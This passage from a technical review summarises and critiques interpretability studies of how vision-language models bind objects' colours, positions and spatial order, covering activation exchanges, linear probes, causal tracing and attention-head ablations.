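Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B finds the colour of a particular shape. They hypothesised that the model gives each object a position code that depends on the object's location but not its appearance. To report a star's colour, the model would first find the star's position code and then read the colour at the image positions with that code. Each object was 56 pixels wide and covered four image positions.

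They first looked for attention heads that perform these two steps. The model saw two objects, for example a red star and a blue cross, and had to complete "This is an image with a red star and a". The right continuation is "blue". In one test, the researchers copied a head's output at the last position from a run in which the two objects had swapped places. If the head carries the target's position, this should direct the model to the red star and change the answer to "red". Heads with this effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21. In another test, the source image had a different object in place of the blue cross, and the heads that carried the new object's colour were mainly in layers 21 to 27. Each test used 50 samples.

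The researchers then changed the position codes directly. The images had four objects in a two-by-two grid, each with its own shape and colour, and the model had to name the colour of a given shape. For two places A and B, they calculated the average difference between the attention keys of the objects there:

D = average over images of ( k_B − k_A )

They added D to the keys at all four image positions of object A and subtracted it from those of object B:

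k_A′ = k_A + D

k_B′ = k_B − D

Suppose each key is the sum of a position code p and a part that depends on the object's appearance. If appearance varies independently of position, the appearance part averages out, which leaves D = p(B) − p(A). The edit then gives each object the other's position code and leaves the rest of its key unchanged. A head that has a query matching the code for position A will attend to the object at B and retrieve that object's colour.

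This worked in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places, when the researchers edited layers 21 to 28. It was far less effective when they edited every layer or only the layers before 21.

The edit changes only the keys, not the content that a head reads, so its success suggests that the colour is still available at the object's own positions late in the language model. This result does not show that each of the four positions represents the whole object, because the head could read a uniform colour from any one of them.

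Assouel and colleagues also linked weak position codes to errors. The model had to describe the one object missing from a caption, and it did worse when the objects shared colours and shapes. They replaced the vector at the last position in layer 18 with an average from images whose objects were more distinct and where the object missing from the caption was in the same place.

| Grid of objects | Distinct objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, after the replacement |
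|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. But some improvement is expected, because the inserted average also gives the later layers the missing object's location, which the model would otherwise have to compute.

The June 2025 version of the paper tested only Qwen2-VL-7B. A blog post, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, describes an independent attempt that reproduced most but not all of the results.

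### Squares with and without their background

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* examines how models represent the order of objects. In its simplest images, three coloured squares form a row or a column, and the model must name the colour of the square on a given side of the middle one. The researchers tested five models with 100 pairs of images for each direction and image type, or 50 for Pixtral-12B. They used only pairs that the model answered correctly without intervention.

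Suppose the base has red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the question asks for the colour to the left of green. In the source, red and blue are in each other's places. The exchange works as follows:

1. Take the vectors of the source's red square, which is on the right, and put them in place of the base's red square, on the left.
2. Take the vectors of the source's blue square, which is on the left, and put them in place of the base's blue square, on the right.
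3. Run the remaining layers and read the answer.

Both colours stay in place, but the red square now has vectors from the right side of an image and the blue square has vectors from the left. If the model uses the order information in these vectors, its answer should change from red to blue.

The researchers first exchanged only the squares' image positions. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this did not reliably change the answer at any layer. They then also exchanged the strip of background in line with each square, which is vertical when the squares form a row. With the strip included, the answer switched as soon as they exchanged the encoder's output, and exchanges in the language model worked up to layer 24.

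The other models also switched their answers when the exchange included the strips, but not always at the same stage. The table gives the main results for four of them, with sizes in image positions.

| Model | Image grid | Square | Strip width | Where exchanging the strips switched the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12 × 12 | 2 × 2 | 4 | From the encoder's output to layer 24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 × 16 | 3 × 3 | 3 | At the encoder's output for rows, but not for columns |
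| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 × 12 | 2 × 2 | 4 | From layer 1 of the language model |
| Pixtral-12B | 15 × 15 | 2 × 2 | 2 | In layers 8 to 17 of the language model |

Qwen3-VL sends features from intermediate encoder layers directly into the first layers of its language model, so exchanging only the encoder's final output leaves some of the original information in place. Pixtral seems to determine the order inside its language model. It also answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, while the other models scored at least 98%.

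In Qwen2-VL, a strip that runs the full height of the grid has 48 image positions, while a square has only four. Exchanging the strips without the squares would show how much of the effect comes from the background alone.

### Why background vectors contain information about order

The researchers trained linear probes on 90 images to predict whether a square was on the left, in the middle or on the right, and tested them on another 30. The probes were almost perfect on the squares. On the background, they gave each strip the label of the square in line with it.

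In Gemma-3, this pattern exists before the first attention layer. The probe gave the matching label an average probability of 0.90 on background in line with a square and 0.20 elsewhere. At that point, a background vector contains its own position embedding but cannot yet contain anything about the squares. In images with a fixed layout, the column alone reveals the order.

Qwen2-VL has no such embedding and introduces position only through attention. Its probe's accuracy was at chance (29%) in layer 0 and reached 100% by layer 10.

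To distinguish order from location, the researchers shifted the row so that the same place held the rightmost square in some images and the leftmost in others. Probes trained on both layouts identified the squares' order with over 99% accuracy at layer 10 of both encoders. The encoders therefore represent order as well as location, at least at the squares themselves.

The language model can also produce its own information about order. The researchers replaced each square's vectors with those of a same-coloured square from the middle of an otherwise empty image, and all background vectors with those of a blank image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% (guessing would give 33%). Exchanging only the squares now switched the answer in layers 11 to 20.

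In a test on photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B failed on 176 of 440 questions about the relative position of two objects. Adding the probes' directions to every image position, with one strength for all images, corrected 42.6% of these failures, compared with 13.1% for random directions. The advantage was smaller when the researchers chose the strength on some failures and tested it on others. For left and right, the probe directions then corrected 10 of 31 failures and random directions corrected five. Since every position receives the same vector, the addition contains no information about which object is on the left. It may make later layers more sensitive to order information that is already there.

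### Implications for exchanges at object patches

An exchange at an object's patches can fail because the original information survives somewhere else, so a failure does not show that the patches lack the information or that the model doesn't use it. In Qwen2-VL, the squares had an order code that could change the answer, but the effect appeared reliably only after the researchers removed the competing information from the encoder.

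The failed exchanges in the later layers of Lepori and colleagues' networks therefore do not show that the patches had lost information about the object's shape and colour. This problem does not affect the successful exchanges in the early layers, where changing the object's patches was enough to change the answer.

The experiment with strips tested spatial order and does not show that shape or colour also spreads into the background. The researchers deliberately kept the colours in place, so the exchange could not reveal where the model stores them. Order is also easier to spread than colour, because everything in the left third of an image is on the left, including the background, but only the red square is red. A background patch has its own location from the start or acquires it through attention, but it can contain the square's colour only if attention copies that colour there.

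The blank-background test is some evidence that colour information remains local at the encoder's output. Qwen2-VL-7B still named the right colour in 60% of cases, and in those images only the squares' own positions could have supplied that information.

In the position-code experiment, Assouel and colleagues changed only the objects' own positions and almost always succeeded, whereas the exchange of squares failed in the same model. Differences in the questions and the edits may explain this. Assouel and colleagues asked for the colour of a named shape, which does not require comparing places, and they edited the keys in all of layers 21 to 28. The experiment that exchanged squares asked about left and right and replaced whole vectors one layer at a time. Researchers could run both interventions on the same images and questions to find out which difference matters.

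### Exchanging dots in a scatter plot

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* used exchanges to study why models misread scatter plots. The researchers tested LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B on 3,968 questions about 768 plots with up to 16 dots. The questions asked for the number of dots, their coordinates, the distance between two dots, the dot with the highest or lowest value, and the average position.

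For pairs of plots, they exchanged vectors inside the vision encoder at the dots' positions, at all other positions, or across a whole layer. An exchange succeeded if the model gave the answer expected for the source plot. At layer 0, exchanging the vectors at the dots' positions succeeded every time in all three models, which is unsurprising because doing so before any attention amounts to replacing the dots in the picture.

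In deeper layers, exchanging the dots generally became less effective relative to exchanging the whole layer, while the effect of exchanging the other positions stayed stable or grew. Exchanging the whole layer consistently worked better than exchanging either part alone. As with the squares, the information that the models use to answer had spread beyond the dots by these layers.

Most of these questions are about location or number. The answer to the question about the highest or lowest dot is a colour and a shape, but the exchange replaces whole vectors, so it cannot separate the two attributes.

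The encoders contained more accurate information than the models gave in their answers. Linear probes recovered the dots' coordinates with 100% accuracy on 400 test images. LLaMA-3.2 listed the coordinates with 91% accuracy on the simplest plots but only 20% on the most crowded. LLaVA-OneVision peaked at 60% and also fell to 20%. The researchers conclude that the main problem is the transfer from the encoder to the language model. The probes cannot show where the coordinates are stored, because each probe received the vectors of all patches at once, about two million numbers for LLaMA-3.2.

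### Restoring one patch at a time

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, asked whether the patches with the greatest effect on a model's output lie on the object that a text describes. They used *causal tracing*, which restores parts of a damaged input's processing. For CLIP, they measured the similarity s between an image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They then added noise to the image and restored the original vector at one patch and one layer. The causal contribution of that vector is

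Γ = ( s_restored − s_noisy ) / ( s_original − s_noisy )

A value of 1 means that restoring one vector recovers all of the lost similarity, and 0 means that it recovers none.

The researchers measured the overlap between the patch and a box around the target as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Across 100 samples, the correlation between this overlap and Γ was only 0.062. In six larger models, including LLaVA-NeXT, DeepSeek-VL and a Qwen-2.5 model, it ranged from −0.022 to 0.091 across two ways of damaging the image. Some single patches still had large effects, and the highest contribution in the Qwen model averaged 0.80 when the researchers blurred the image.

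These correlations are weaker evidence against localised information than they appear, partly because of how the study measures overlap. A patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores 1/20, or 0.05. In one example, the paper treats a patch with a contribution of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as poorly aligned with the target, though the patch could lie entirely inside the box. Other influential patches in that example had no overlap, which is clearer evidence that patches outside the target matter.

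Restoring one vector at a time can also miss information that several patches share. If a model needs most of an object's patches to recognise it, restoring any one of them may have little effect. Lepori and colleagues' four-patch exchange avoids this by changing all of an object's patches together.

Causal tracing also differs from an interchange intervention in that it inserts values from the undamaged version of the same image. It can therefore show that a patch helps restore the output, but not which property of the object the patch supplied. A patch that restores the match with "the lady with the blue shirt" might contain information about the person, the shirt, the colour or the setting.

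### Object and relation matches between whole images

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models with a different version of RMTS. Each trial has four images, which contain three objects each in the main experiment. Two sample images share a made-up name and a pattern, such as small, large, small. The model has to choose which of the other two images has the same name. The correct image repeats the pattern with new objects. The other reuses objects from the samples in a different pattern, so a model that matched objects instead of patterns would choose it. Lepori and colleagues' version has no such competing image.

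The researchers presented each of 729 trials in both orders, which gave 1,458 answers per model. Larger models generally chose the relational match more often. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate was 50.0% at 0.8 billion parameters, 77.3% at 4 billion and 89.3% at 9 billion. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the relational match every time.

In the open models, the researchers took one vector per image at every layer of the language model and calculated the similarity between each pair of the four vectors. They compared these similarities with two ideal patterns. Both samples resemble the image with the same relation in the relational pattern, and the image with the same objects in the object pattern. The two patterns correlate at −0.5 across the six pairs of images, so a layer that closely fits one will fit the other badly.

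In the Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, early layers fitted the object pattern and later layers fitted the relational pattern. The change came about 45% of the way through the 4-billion model and 30% of the way through the 9-billion model. The 0.8-billion model fitted the object pattern at every layer.

Minegishi and colleagues also intervened on single attention heads in Gemma-4-26B. They copied each head's output at the last position from a trial in which the relational match was image B into one in which it was image A. The head that most strongly supported the relational answer was in layer 28 of 30, and the one that most strongly supported the object match was in layer 12. Five other models, tested on 30 trials each, also had their strongest relational head in the second half of the network.

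Across 60 answers, removing the three strongest relational heads from Gemma-4-26B lowered its rate of relational choices from 100% to 50%, which is chance. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rate stayed at 100% with these heads removed.

These interventions show that the heads matter for direct answers, but not necessarily that they compute the relation. The correct letter changes from A to B between the two trials, so intervening on a late head that only passes on the chosen letter would have the same effect. Researchers could check this with source trials that change the relation but keep the same correct letter.

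The order of the stages resembles the one Lepori and colleagues found in CLIP, where attention within objects comes before attention between them. But Minegishi and colleagues measured the language model, not the vision encoder, and they took each vector from the image's last position. That position can gather information from the whole image, so its vector could reflect a pattern of sizes or colours even if no single patch represents a whole object.
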